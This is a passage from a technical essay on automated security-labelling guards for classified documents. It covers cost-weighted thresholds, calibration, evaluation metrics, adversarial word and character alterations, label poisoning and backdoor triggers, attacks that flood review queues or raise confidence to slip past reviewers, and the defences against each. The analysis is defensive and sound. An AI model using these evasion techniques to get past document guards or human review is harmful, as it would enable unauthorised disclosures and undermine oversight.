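| Less than 0.95 | Release everything |
| 0.95 to 67.5 | Setting A |
| 67.5 to 540 | Setting B |
| More than 540 | Block everything |

The office doesn't need to know exactly how many over-restrictions are as bad as one unauthorised disclosure. If one official says 100 and another says 400, both should choose B. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* develops this idea for any number of classifiers and settings. Its method keeps those that would do the least harm under some combination of error weights and document mix, and discards the rest.

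If the estimates fall in different rows, the choice depends on their average, weighted by probability. For example, if a disclosure is equally likely to cost 20 or 500, the average is 260 and B is better, although A would be better at 20. A small chance of a very large cost can therefore make B the better choice.

If one unauthorised disclosure is as bad as 1,000 over-restrictions, blocking everything is better than using either setting. Someone who weighs the errors this way needs a better classifier or a stricter setting than B.

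This arithmetic assumes that 3,600 blocked documents do 3,600 times the harm of one, but the harm could grow faster than that. Setting B blocks 40% of legitimate traffic, and if staff respond by sending documents some other way, the guard will not check them and the table will not include the resulting disclosures.

The break-even point also depends on how many of the documents are classified. If only 500 of the 10,000 were classified and the error rates stayed the same, B would prevent 20 disclosures and add 2,850 over-restrictions. B would then be justified only if one disclosure did more harm than 142.5 over-restrictions.

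### More than two levels

With several security levels, the office needs a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each combination of true and predicted label. In this example, the penalty is 10 for a label one level too low and 50 for a label two levels too low. For a label that is too high, the penalty is 1 per level.

| True label | Assign UNCLASSIFIED | Assign RESTRICTED | Assign SECRET |
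|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| RESTRICTED | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| SECRET | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The expected cost of assigning label $j$ is the sum of the costs in its column, each multiplied by the probability $p_i$ of the true label in that row:

$$E_j = \sum_i p_i \, C_{ij}$$

Suppose the model gives a document a 55% probability of being UNCLASSIFIED, 30% of being RESTRICTED and 15% of being SECRET. The expected costs are:

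- UNCLASSIFIED: 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 10.5
- RESTRICTED: 0.55 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.05
- SECRET: 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.4

The rule assigns SECRET even though it is the least likely of the three labels. This makes sense because the output is now a decision about how to handle the document, not a guess about what it is. Elkan compares it with refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

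To label a document UNCLASSIFIED, the model must give that label a probability of at least 91% if the only alternative is RESTRICTED, and just over 96% if the only alternative is SECRET.

Some cost matrices prevent the decision rule from ever assigning a particular label. If an office judged over-classification harmless and set its cost to zero, assigning SECRET would never carry a penalty. The rule would then mark every document SECRET, making the classifier unnecessary.

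### A cautious rule makes lockouts easier

With the costs above, SECRET has a lower expected cost than RESTRICTED when

$$2p_U + p_R < p_U + 10p_S$$

where the subscripts stand for the three labels. Since the probabilities add up to one, this simplifies to $p_S > 1/11$, or about 9%. An attacker who wants to keep readers away from a RESTRICTED document no longer has to convince the model that it is probably SECRET. A 9% suspicion is enough.

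In the simple word-scoring model from the discussion of altered documents, each telling word adds 1 to the score. If a document starts with a 2% probability of being SECRET, adding one such word raises this to 5%, two to 13%, three to 29% and four to 53%. If nearly all the remaining probability is on a single label, the attacker needs four words to get the document labelled SECRET under the usual rule but only two under the cautious one.

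The cautious rule makes leaks harder to cause. To get a SECRET document labelled RESTRICTED, an attacker must push the probability of SECRET below 9% instead of below 50%, which takes an extra 2.3 points on the model's scale. Getting a label raised becomes easier by the same amount. Changing how the two errors are weighted doesn't make the model itself any harder to manipulate.

Nobody seems to have repeated the NATO attacks with a cautious rule, but the results suggest that one might have stopped many of the simulated leaks, while blocking at least as many unclassified documents. If a document were so badly garbled that the model could rely only on the mix of labels in that archive, the usual rule would label it UNCLASSIFIED, even though the model gave a 59% probability to the higher labels. A guard with a 1% limit would block it. The benefit depends on the model's probabilities reflecting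 how little garbled text reveals, which is far from certain.

### Richter and Wrona's scores

In research on NATO labels, the closest thing to a cost matrix is in Richter and Wrona's *Devil in the details*. They worked with three levels, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and objected that accuracy ignores both the order of the levels and the direction of an error. They gave each error a signed distance of +1 or +2 if the label was one or two levels too high, and −1 or −2 if it was one or two levels too low. They then added up the positive and negative distances separately to give each classifier an over-classification score and an under-classification score.

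The researchers used the two scores to help choose between models. They plotted accuracy against the direction of the errors for many versions of a neural network, and noticed that one random-forest model clearly tended to over-classify.

The same method works on the FRUS results that Sariçiçek and Dener published. The 109 labels that were too high were off by a total of 124 levels, and the 81 that were too low were off by 87. With every level weighted equally, the classifier leans towards over-restriction. If each level of under-classification counts ten times as much, the comparison becomes 124 against 870, and most of the harm comes from disclosure.

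Richter and Wrona called the choice of equal distances arbitrary and said that subject-matter experts would have to determine how serious each error really is. They left training a classifier with those values for future work, and suggested giving more weight to labels that are too low, or to errors on the most highly classified documents.

They considered under-classification the worse error, describing it as a major risk of leaks and over-classification as an important but "mostly harmless" inconvenience. "Mostly harmless" is a reasonable description when the over-classified document is a 1950s committee paper, but not when it is an urgent warning. The phrase is also hard to turn into a number, and as the cost matrix showed, a small cost and a zero cost lead to very different classifiers.

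### When the probabilities are wrong

A rule that weighs the two errors by their expected harm is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If a model gives a thousand documents a 1% probability of being classified, about ten of them should turn out to be classified. A model whose probabilities match actual frequencies in this way is calibrated, and many neural networks are not.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, uses simulated data to show how much this can matter. One document in ten belonged to a rare class, and missing one counted as twice the loss of a false alarm. When the probabilities were deliberately distorted, the limit from the formula gave 60% of the loss from ignoring the data, while the best possible limit on the same scores gave 37%. Developers can close such a gap by correcting the probabilities, or by testing limits on labelled documents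 held back from training and choosing the best.

Checking a limit as low as 1% takes many documents. An office would have to examine about 300 documents that scored just below the limit, and find none that was classified, to be reasonably confident that the true rate was under 1%.

Even a well-calibrated model goes wrong when the mix of documents changes. Elkan gives a correction for this. If a share $b$ of the training documents had a certain label and a share $b'$ of the documents in use have it, the probability $p$ should become $p'$, where

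$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Richter and Wrona trained their model on equal numbers of documents at each level, although only about 15% of the archive was TOP SECRET. If such a model gives a document a 50% chance of being TOP SECRET, correcting for the archive's actual proportions lowers that to about 26%. Without the correction, the model would use the highest label too often. The correction assumes that documents with the same label look the same in the training collection and the collection being classified, which is doubtful when one is from the Cold War and the other is recent.

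Some developers instead try to build the costs into the model by changing how many documents of each kind it is trained on. To move the limit from 50% to 1%, they would have to keep only one in 99 of the unclassified training documents, so a collection of 9,000 would shrink to 91. Elkan found that such rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian methods and decision trees, two standard types of classifier. He recommends training on the documents as they are and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards, which also lets an office change its costs without retraining the model.

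### Which measure should a buyer ask for?

The common measures of performance give conflicting verdicts on settings A and B:

| Measure | Setting A | Setting B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 63.9% | A |
| Macro F1 | 80.6% | 55.2% | A |
| False negative rate (classified documents released) | 5% | 1% | B |
| Equal error rate | same | same | no difference |
| Average cost per document, disclosure costs 20 | 0.19 | 0.38 | A |
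| Average cost per document, disclosure costs 99 | 0.59 | 0.46 | B |

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so a buyer who relies on it has accepted that the two errors are equally bad, which is implausible for secrets. In the cable results from Sariçiçek and Dener, the model set 26 labels too low and 9 too high, all by one level. If each label that is too low has a weight of 10 and each label that is too high has a weight of 1, the low ones account for 260 of the weighted total of 269. Correcting nine labels of either kind would raise accuracy by one percentage point, but it would reduce the weighted total by 3% for the high labels and 33% for the low ones.

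F1 can penalise misses much more heavily than false alarms, as Ferrer's examples show. In a set of 1,000 items with 100 in the class of interest, a classifier that makes 90 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.69, while one that makes 90 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.18. The two errors have equal weight in one part of the formula, but a miss also removes a correct detection. F1 therefore has a built-in cost ratio, which was not chosen to reflect the harm from a leaked document. *Is $F_1$ Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes a different criticism, that F1 treats all errors as equal, and proposes a score with an explicit cost ratio.

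Another problem with macro F1 is that it averages scores from separate yes-or-no tests, one for each label. As Ferrer points out, those tests could give one document several labels or none, but a real classifier must choose exactly one.

The false negative rate measures the error security officers worry about most, but it is easy to game when used alone, since a guard that blocks everything has a rate of zero.

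The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of classified documents the classifier misses equals the share of unclassified documents it wrongly holds. It can help in comparing two models, but it can't distinguish A from B, because they are settings of the same model. There is also no reason to run a guard at that point unless it happens to have the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each error and the document mix. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against this measure when users will receive a firm decision, because testers find the setting using the test data. It recommends expected cost instead.

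Expected cost is the best choice here, provided the buyer states the costs and the share of classified documents. It also allows a comparison with having no classifier and blocking everything. At a disclosure cost of 99, blocking everything in the batch costs 9,000, setting A costs 5,850 and setting B costs 4,590. Setting B therefore removes about half the cost of having no classifier, a smaller benefit than "99% of classified documents caught" suggests.

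A buyer who can't state the costs should ask for the full confusion matrix at several settings and a measure of how accurate the probabilities are. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends log loss or the Brier score when costs are uncertain or variable. Log loss averages the same $-\log p$ penalty that developers use in training, and the Brier score is based on the squared gap between the probabilities and the truth. Both in effect average over many possible cost ratios. They suit an office that expects its costs to change, but it can't use them to choose a setting.

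### Who sets the costs?

Ferrer recommends setting costs in consultation with experts in the task. For security labels, no single expert sees the effects of both errors. A security officer will tend to set $C_{under}$ very high, while the commander or ally who needs the document bears $C_{over}$. A fair cost matrix needs input from both, and someone senior enough to settle disagreements between them.

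Most people can't say how harmful a disclosure is in the abstract. They can more easily say how many routine supply messages they would delay by a day to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of one CONFIDENTIAL report. Their answers will be rough, but the batch example shows that a rough answer is often enough. A rough ratio that somebody has defended is better than the ratio of 1 implied by the default rule.

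One ratio won't suit every document. In Elkan's credit card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of that payment, so the right decision differs between a $10 purchase and a $10,000 one. The harm from a wrong label varies similarly. If disclosing a weather report for a rescue flight that leaves in an hour would do 20 units of harm and delaying it would do 10, the report should be withheld only if its probability of being classified is above 33%. By the next day, delay might do only 0.1 units of harm, and the limit would fall to 0.5%. A report with a 5% probability of being classified should therefore be released today, but withheld if the decision is made tomorrow.

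A guard can't work out the deadline from the text alone, so somebody has to declare it. That creates a new weakness, because an insider who can mark any document as urgent can raise the limit for it. An office could reduce the risk by letting only a few people declare urgency and by recording each declaration.

The costs may still be uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* represents them with a probability distribution and trains the classifier to minimise the average cost. This is sensible when the costs are simply unknown, but it doesn't help when two departments disagree about whose losses should count.

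### Capping one error instead

Organisations that will never agree on how heavily to weigh a leak can instead cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible, an approach called Neyman–Pearson classification. A typical rule would release no more than 1% of classified documents and hold back as few unclassified ones as possible.

A cap is easier to explain to a minister than a ratio of 67.5, and it suits cases where law or policy sets an absolute maximum. But capping one error can make the other very large. With the two settings above, the office must use B to meet a 1% cap, and so hold back 3,600 harmless documents. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) show that a classifier can keep both error rates low if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided, which in practice means passing them to a person.

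A cap also implies a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. Choosing B over A in the original batch implies that a disclosure is more than 67.5 times as harmful as an over-restriction. If the share of classified documents halves, the same choice implies a ratio of more than 142.5, even though the harm from each error is unchanged. Ferrer gives a case where the implied ratio is the opposite of what the office intended. The office insists on finding 95% of the important cases because it thinks misses are very serious, but its chosen setting makes sense only if a false alarm is twice as harmful as a miss. This can happen when the classifier is good enough to catch more than 95% with few extra false alarms.

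It is also hard to be sure that a classifier meets its cap. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains that no classifier trained on a limited number of examples can guarantee this, and that a standard method fails to meet the cap even on average. This is probably because a setting that just meets the cap on the development data tends to do slightly worse on new data. Huang proposes corrected methods that aim to meet the cap either on average or with high probability.

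Small test sets make this worse. The Gazi cable test had 66 SECRET documents. Even if a classifier had found all 66, its true miss rate could have been as high as 4.4%, so the test could not have confirmed that it met a 1% cap.

Ferrer suggests a compromise for offices that must have a minimum standard. The office finds the cost ratio at which an existing classifier just meets the standard, decides whether that ratio is reasonable, and then uses it to choose settings and compare later models. If a new model has a lower expected cost but fails the standard, the office can reject the model or reconsider the ratio.

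## Which defences work, and which error do they leave behind?

Changing the cost ratio leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers alter copies of some training documents and retrain the model on a mixture of real and altered text (*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, 2026). Pizzimenti, Oberti, Wrona and Calzarossa tried this on the NATO classifier they had attacked. The retrained versions did well on altered documents but made about twice as many errors on ordinary ones.

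### Retraining the NATO classifier

| Changes used in retraining | Accuracy on ordinary documents | Accuracy on altered documents | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.2% | – | – |
| Characters | 74.2% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Synonyms | 72.9% | 88.6% | 17.0% |
| Both | 72.3% | 86.4% | 6.8% |

The clearest result is that retraining on both kinds of change made the model less accurate on ordinary documents. If the researchers measured this on their 4,329 validation documents, the original model made about 554 errors and the retrained model about 1,199. They don't report whether the roughly 645 additional wrong labels were too low or too high, which is a serious gap.

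The figures for altered documents are harder to interpret because it is unclear what counted as success. The model may have had to detect the alteration, or to label the document correctly despite it. If the task was to detect alterations, and the test contained only altered documents, every failure would be a false negative and the last two columns would add up to 100%. They do for character changes, but they add up to 105.6% for synonyms and 93.2% for both.

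If the task was to give the right label, the character result is very odd, because the retrained model would have labelled 93.6% of garbled documents correctly but only 74.2% of clean ones. That could happen if the garbled test documents were copies of training documents, or if the researchers garbled only documents that were easy to label.

My best guess would be awkward to prove, but noticing tampering in a mixture of altered and untouched documents would fit all three rows.

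If there were equal numbers of altered and untouched documents, the figures would imply false alarms on 6.4%, 5.8% and 20.4% of the untouched ones respectively. False alarms would also explain part of the fall in ordinary accuracy if untouched documents flagged as altered counted as mislabelled.

The task may instead have been to give the right label. If 59% of the test documents were classified, as in the archive, and a false negative was a classified document with too low a label, then labels that were too low would make up about 10 of the 11.4 percentage points of error after synonym training. After training on both kinds of change, they would make up only 4 of the 13.6 points, and most errors would be labels that were too high. So on either interpretation, the model trained on both kinds of change let fewer altered documents through than the synonym model did, but wrongly restricted more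 documents.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many documents attackers alter. In the case most favourable to retraining, the original model gets every altered document wrong and the retrained model gets 86.4% of them right. Retraining then reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 15% of incoming documents. If they alter one in 1,000, retraining adds about 172 errors on ordinary documents for every error it prevents on an altered one. That might be acceptable for weapon designs, but hardly for supply messages.

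An office could avoid most of this loss by keeping the original model for labelling and using the retrained one only to raise alarms. Labels on ordinary documents would stay 87.2% accurate, and the retrained model's errors on those documents would be false alarms instead of wrong labels.

### Must ordinary accuracy fall?

Other studies disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in models trained on altered data to detect biased text, which varies with the model's size and design. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance.

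They studied models that give a text a score, such as how well a passage answers a search query. An attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage come first, for example. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $s(x')$ that of an altered copy, most of their training methods add the penalty

$$w \, \max(0, \; s(x') - s(x))^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the defence. The penalty is zero unless the alteration has raised the score.

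The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against a small Qwen3 model that ranks search results:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on simple edits | Trained on inserted text | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 94.2% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 80.8% |
| Plausible word replacements | 93.8% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 21.1% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

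Training the model against one attack did little to stop the others, and sometimes made them slightly more successful. Inserted sentences almost stopped working once the model had trained on them, but plausible word replacements, the attack most similar to the NATO synonyms, succeeded more than 90% of the time regardless of the training. With combined training, the model's average score on ordinary search tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

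The contrast with the NATO result may come from how heavily the researchers altered their training text. Tamber and colleagues chose a medium strength because it gave the lowest error on unaltered text, and they made a single small change to each training text. If Pizzimenti and colleagues retrained on documents with 10% or 40% of the words altered, as in their attacks, much of their training text was badly damaged. Smaller changes might have reduced accuracy less, but they might also have given less protection.

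The attacks succeeded so often partly because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of changes and try 256 versions in each. For a Llama 3 model that scores chatbot answers, combined training cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and raised the average number of rounds from 98 to 276. Tamber and colleagues warn that a test with fewer rounds can make a model look more robust than it is. Defences are often less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

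A developer could adapt the one-sided penalty to security labels by penalising the model only when an alteration lowers a document's label. This would focus the defence on unauthorised disclosure, but it would not prevent over-restriction, as when someone pads the museum notice with military words.

Retraining also requires a correct label for every altered copy, which is hard to supply when words are replaced with antonyms. The NATO figures cover only character changes and synonyms.

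### Repairing the text first

A filter can undo some alterations before the model reads the document. It can replace a letter from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary one, and delete invisible characters that split a word. The model can then label both the original text and the repaired copy, and the system can hold the document only if the two labels differ. This is better than blocking every document with unusual characters, which would be a mistake in an alliance whose members write Greek, Turkish and Bulgarian names.

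Spelling correction deals with ordinary letters in the wrong places. *A new document classification algorithm against malicious data leakage attacks* (Kesenek, Özçelik and Kaya, 2022) tested it against 18 alterations, from adding letters to summarising the whole document. The documents had three labels: secret, public material from an organisation, and material unrelated to that organisation.

Their classifier combines several kinds of evidence so that one alteration can't remove all of it. Character sequences still provide evidence when a single letter in a word changes, and word sequences with gaps still do after some reordering. Latent semantic analysis links words that appear in similar documents, which should help with synonyms. Three models then vote on the label.

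Putting a random letter in the middle of every word harmed a rival neural network more than any other alteration, cutting its accuracy from 99.7% to 54.8%. With spelling correction, the accuracy of Kesenek and colleagues' method fell only from 99.5% to 99.2%. Their method gave 98 of the 214 secret test documents a lower label without correction, but only 12 with it. Correction therefore prevented many simulated disclosures without adding any over-restriction, since the method labelled no harmless document secret in either case.

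Spelling correction worked best as the first step. When the researchers replaced every "e" with "1", their classifier missed 74 secret documents without correction and 11 when correction came first. It missed 71 when correction came after the software had cut words down to their stems, presumably because too little of each word remained. Correction also failed when the researchers removed all the spaces, since there were no separate words to correct. The classifier then missed 27 secret documents without correction and 29 with it.

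The published results for letters added to the ends of words contain a mistake. The table lists 201 secret documents labelled correctly and 130 labelled too low, but there were only 214 secret documents. The 130 should probably be 13, which would raise the accuracy from the published 92.6% to about 99%.

Most of the remaining errors were secret documents that the classifier missed, which risks unauthorised disclosure. Allowing for that correction, the method with correction at the start missed between 8 and 29 of the 214 secret documents, depending on the alteration, and wrongly labelled at most 6 of the roughly 1,450 other documents secret. This was probably partly because secret documents made up only 12% of the training collection. But damaged text did not always get the most common label. With a random letter at the start of every word, a simpler classifier put all 214 secret documents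 in the unrelated group, even though the organisation's public documents were more common in training. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fallback explanation for the NATO results.

This method is unlikely to score 99% in a military guard. The tests altered words indiscriminately, whereas the strongest NATO attack chose the influential ones. The synonym test was too weak to distinguish the methods, since even the undefended neural network scored 99.3%. The labels were also unusually easy to learn, and 593 of the 680 secret documents came from a single collection of Mormon material. Sariçiçek and Dener used the same method as the older word-pattern classifier in their comparison, and it found only 15% of the SECRET cables even without an attack.

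An attacker who knows about the corrector can also look for a misspelling that it will turn into the wrong word. Correctors can make this mistake without an attacker, as when the missile name "TOW" became "OW". Adding military names to the dictionary would help, but a complete list of current code names would itself be secret.

A spelling corrector doesn't catch synonym substitutions because the new words are spelled correctly. The literature review in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* mentions a method that detects word changes by comparing word frequencies in the original and altered texts. A guard often has no original to compare against. It could look for unusually rare words instead, but technical reports contain many of these even when nobody has altered them.

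### Limiting what attackers learn

Many attacks depend on changing a document, seeing the result and trying again. Showing the classifier's probability makes this much easier. In the worked example, the ambush report's probability of being labelled "classified" falls from 95% to 88% after one alteration and to 73% after two, so an attacker who sees those numbers knows the changes are working. The label stays "classified" both times, so an attacker who sees only the label learns very little.

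Limiting the number of attempts also helps. At 256 versions a round, attacks needed about 25,000 scores on average against the undefended Llama 3 model and about 71,000 against the model with combined training. A guard can easily refuse that many, but it can't stop an attacker from practising on a substitute model. Reports of robustness tests therefore need to state how much information the attacker has, as *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* does for its two attack scenarios.

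Both limits can cause over-restriction. A headquarters in a crisis may send hundreds of legitimate documents in an hour and reach a cap meant for attackers. Hiding the probability removes a warning that honest staff could use, such as the 39% chance that a document labelled CONFIDENTIAL is SECRET. The sensible compromise is to show probabilities to reviewers and only the decision to the sender.

Protecting against poisoned training data requires separate measures, because none of these limits would stop someone from deliberately mislabelling documents for months before the next retraining. An office can record who supplied each label, cap each person's share of the labels, and require a second person to approve changes to old ones. It can also keep a trusted set of documents out of training and compare each new model with the previous one on that set. If the new model gives lower labels to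 reports about howitzers, for example, the office should find out why. This check will miss a backdoor triggered only by a word that is absent from the trusted set.

### Mathematical guarantees

Certified robustness means a proof that no change of a specified kind can alter the prediction for a particular document. In the word-scoring example, the ambush report starts at −1 and its four telling words bring it to 3. Suppose there is a fixed list of synonyms, and the weakest synonym for each telling word still adds 0.5. The lowest possible score is then

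$$-1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 1$$

This corresponds to 73%, so the report stays "classified" whichever listed synonyms the attacker chooses. If the weakest synonyms added only 0.2 each, the score could fall to −0.2, or 45%, and the "classified" label would no longer be guaranteed.

The calculation is harder for a neural network because the effect of one word depends on the others. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) use growth bounds, which limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Both concern word substitution, so their guarantees don't extend to a misspelling or an added paragraph.

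Another approach, randomised masking, hides most of the words in many copies of the document, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. If each copy of a 300-word page shows 30 random words and an attacker has altered three words on the page, about 27% of the copies contain an altered word. The attack can change at most those votes, so with two possible labels, it cannot have changed the result if the winner has more than 77% of the vote. But if the attacker has altered 30 words, the smaller amount in the NATO experiment, about 96% of the copies contain at least one, and no majority is large enough to guarantee the result. Masking is also poorly suited to a long report with one SECRET paragraph, because most copies would show little of that paragraph.

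A certificate proves only that the classifier's label will not change, so it applies equally to a wrong label, such as UNCLASSIFIED on a secret document.

### Treating suspicious documents as secret

Treating every suspicious document as highly classified prevents disclosure whenever the detector detects the tampering, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to block documents. He no longer needs to know which words make a supply schedule look secret, because he can simply make the tampering obvious. A better detector makes this attack more reliable. If the NATO model really did detect 93.6% of character changes, the rule would let him block about 94 of every 100 documents he altered in that way.

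Labelling every flagged document SECRET would also harm honest senders. Suppose a guard handles 10,000 documents a day, of which attackers have altered 10, and its detector catches 93.6% of the altered documents but wrongly flags 6.4% of the rest. It would flag about nine altered documents and 639 untouched ones. Hundreds of files a day would then carry false markings, and anyone who later summarised one would copy the marking into a new document. A strange spelling is also not evidence that disclosure would do damage.

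Quarantine is better because it holds the document without changing its label, but it still keeps readers from the document until somebody reviews it. At five minutes each, reviewing the 650 or so flagged documents would take about 54 hours, or a full working day for about seven people. An attacker who planted odd characters in a common template could cause thousands more documents to be flagged.

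Fast review needs a deadline, and the office has to decide what happens when nobody meets it:

| Response to a flagged document | If it is an altered secret | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Label it highly classified | Stays inside | Blocked until someone corrects the label |
| Quarantine with no deadline | Stays inside unless a reviewer errs | Delayed indefinitely |
| Review, then release at the deadline | Gets out if the queue is too long | Short delay |
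| Review, then block at the deadline | Stays inside unless a reviewer errs | Blocked if the queue is too long |

Someone who floods the queue can get a secret released if documents go out when the deadline passes, or keep a warning from an ally if they stay blocked. The right default therefore depends on the document, as the release limit does.

The best way to shorten the queue is to resolve easy cases without a reviewer. When a filter has repaired odd characters, the guard can show the sender the repaired text, ask for confirmation and send only that version if its label permits. This takes an honest sender a minute, and any secret is checked without the characters that disguised it. The method doesn't work if malicious software controls the sender's computer and can confirm the text itself. It also doesn't work when synonyms disguise the secret, because the filter has nothing to repair.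 Those documents still need a reviewer who knows the subject.

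## Can human reviewers catch the wrong labels?

A reviewer who knows the subject can recognise an ambush plan whatever its label, so human review should stop some of the errors that a classifier and its technical defences let through. But few offices can afford to have someone read every document closely, and a classifier's suggestion can sway the person checking it. In experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, some wrong suggestions left reviewers less accurate than they were without help.

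### Reading the doubtful documents first

Richter and Wrona tested classifiers for use in the NATO Information Clearing House, a planned checkpoint for documents that pass between networks with different security levels. The checkpoint would enforce the rules on what may pass and record every exchange. Its staff could also spot documents that someone had mislabelled, by accident or on purpose, but reading everything by hand would slow the exchange down.

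Under the proposal, the classifier suggests a label for each document and gives a confidence level. Staff concentrate on the low-confidence documents and check the others only as far as audit and security rules require. Richter and Wrona ruled out labelling without staff because no classifier was accurate enough and because of NATO's security accreditation requirements.

They aimed for only 80% accuracy because a person would still check the output. They admitted that this threshold was arbitrary and recommended a proper study of how accurate a classifier has to be for each use.

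The office also has to decide which documents count as doubtful. Richter and Wrona suggested measuring accuracy at each confidence score on documents with known labels. The office could then set a threshold score above which there is 99% statistical confidence that at least 95% of the labels are right. They didn't complete this step, because algorithms calculate confidence differently and a score of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

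Here is how the design might work for an invented batch of 1,000 documents, with a classifier that is right 80% of the time:

| | Documents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, read closely | 300 | 165 |
| High confidence, checked lightly | 700 | 35 |

If reviewers closely read less than a third of the batch and correct every error in those documents, the number of wrong labels falls from 200 to 35. For ordinary errors, this is a very good result for the effort. But the 95% standard does not distinguish between labels that are too high and those that are too low, so all 35 remaining errors could be secret documents labelled too low.

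Suppose the classifier labels one document UNCLASSIFIED and another SECRET, each with 90% confidence and a 10% chance that the other label is right. The cost matrix used earlier assigns 50 to a SECRET document labelled UNCLASSIFIED and 2 to the opposite error, so the expected costs are 5 and 0.2. A reviewer with time for only one should read the document labelled UNCLASSIFIED. An office could arrange this by sorting the review queue by expected cost instead of confidence, without changing the classifier.

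### When a wrong label comes with high confidence

Both ways of sorting depend on the classifier's probabilities giving some warning of its mistakes. An attacker can remove that warning, but hiding telling words may not be enough. In the word-scoring example, hiding the ambush report's four telling words changes its label to "unclassified" with only 73% confidence. If staff closely read everything below 90%, someone will open the report and see the ambush.

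The first four changes make the classifier mislabel the report. If the attacker then adds two reassuring words, the classifier's confidence rises to about 95%, and the report gets past staff with only a light check.

The 95% accuracy standard offers no protection here, because the office would have measured accuracy on unaltered documents. Sorting by expected cost helps only a little, because the two words that raise the classifier's confidence also lower the expected cost of a leak.

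The same method can also cause over-restriction. A harmless supply schedule that gets a SECRET label with high confidence will stay blocked until somebody complains. An attacker could also push harmless documents towards the middle of the scale, which would leave reviewers less time for real secrets.

High-confidence errors also happen without an attacker. A secret report on a new programme might consist almost entirely of budget language that appeared only in unclassified papers in the training data. The model would then label the report unclassified with high confidence. It would also repeat, with high confidence, any mistake that officials made consistently in its training labels.

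Random checks are the obvious remedy, and they work better over time than for any one document. Suppose reviewers closely read a random 10% of the high-confidence documents. A single altered secret then has a 90% chance of avoiding them. But if an insider sends 22 such documents, the chance that none of them lands in the sample is

$$0.9^{22} \approx 0.10$$

So there is about a 90% chance that a reviewer will read at least one closely, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. Random checks are also the only way the office can find out how often its high-confidence labels are wrong.

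### How a wrong suggestion affects the reviewer

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested whether Sandia's reviewers notice when a suggested label is wrong. The reviewers were technical experts who label documents by comparing them with a classification guide.

Fourteen reviewers each judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines from documents on one weapon system. Sixteen excerpts were classified and eight were not. Half of the 24 came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Some suggestions imitated the output of a machine-learning classifier, with a score and the terms that produced it. Others imitated a program that applied the rules in the classification guide. The researchers told the reviewers that the final decision was up to the reviewers.

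They measured accuracy with a statistic called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of classified excerpts that a reviewer called classified, and $F$ is the share of unclassified excerpts that the reviewer wrongly called classified. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with $H$ = 80% and $F$ = 20% scores about 1.7. One who answers "classified" to 80% of both kinds scores 0, so excessive caution alone does not raise the score.

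Correct suggestions raised reviewers' $d'$ above its unaided level, and wrong suggestions lowered it. The most worrying result was that reviewers' accuracy fell 25% below the baseline on classified excerpts that the imitation classifier had labelled "unclassified". Sandia withheld the actual accuracy for security reasons, but if unaided reviewers had recognised 80% of the classified excerpts, a 25% drop would reduce that to 60%.

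On those excerpts, the screen still listed and highlighted the same terms as when the suggestion was correct, yet some reviewers accepted the wrong answer. When the imitation rule-based program wrongly suggested "unclassified", it showed no rules and highlighted nothing, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with more information.

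That conclusion is plausible but not well established. The two kinds of suggestion differed in more than how much they explained, since one showed a numerical score and the other was supposed to come from the official guide. If the researchers divided the wrong suggestions evenly, each reviewer saw only two classified excerpts wrongly labelled "unclassified" with an explanation, which makes 28 judgements in all. The researchers also compared six kinds of suggestion with the baseline and mention no correction for multiple comparisons, so one moderately strong result is more likely to be a fluke.

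Reviewers who correctly answered "unclassified" took significantly longer when the suggestion was wrongly "classified", presumably because they searched the paragraph for a secret that wasn't there. In a busy office, this would delay unclassified documents even when every final label was right. Some reviewers might also stop searching and accept the higher label, as many derivative classifiers told the Defense Department's inspectors they did when in doubt.

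### Full documents and a working guide

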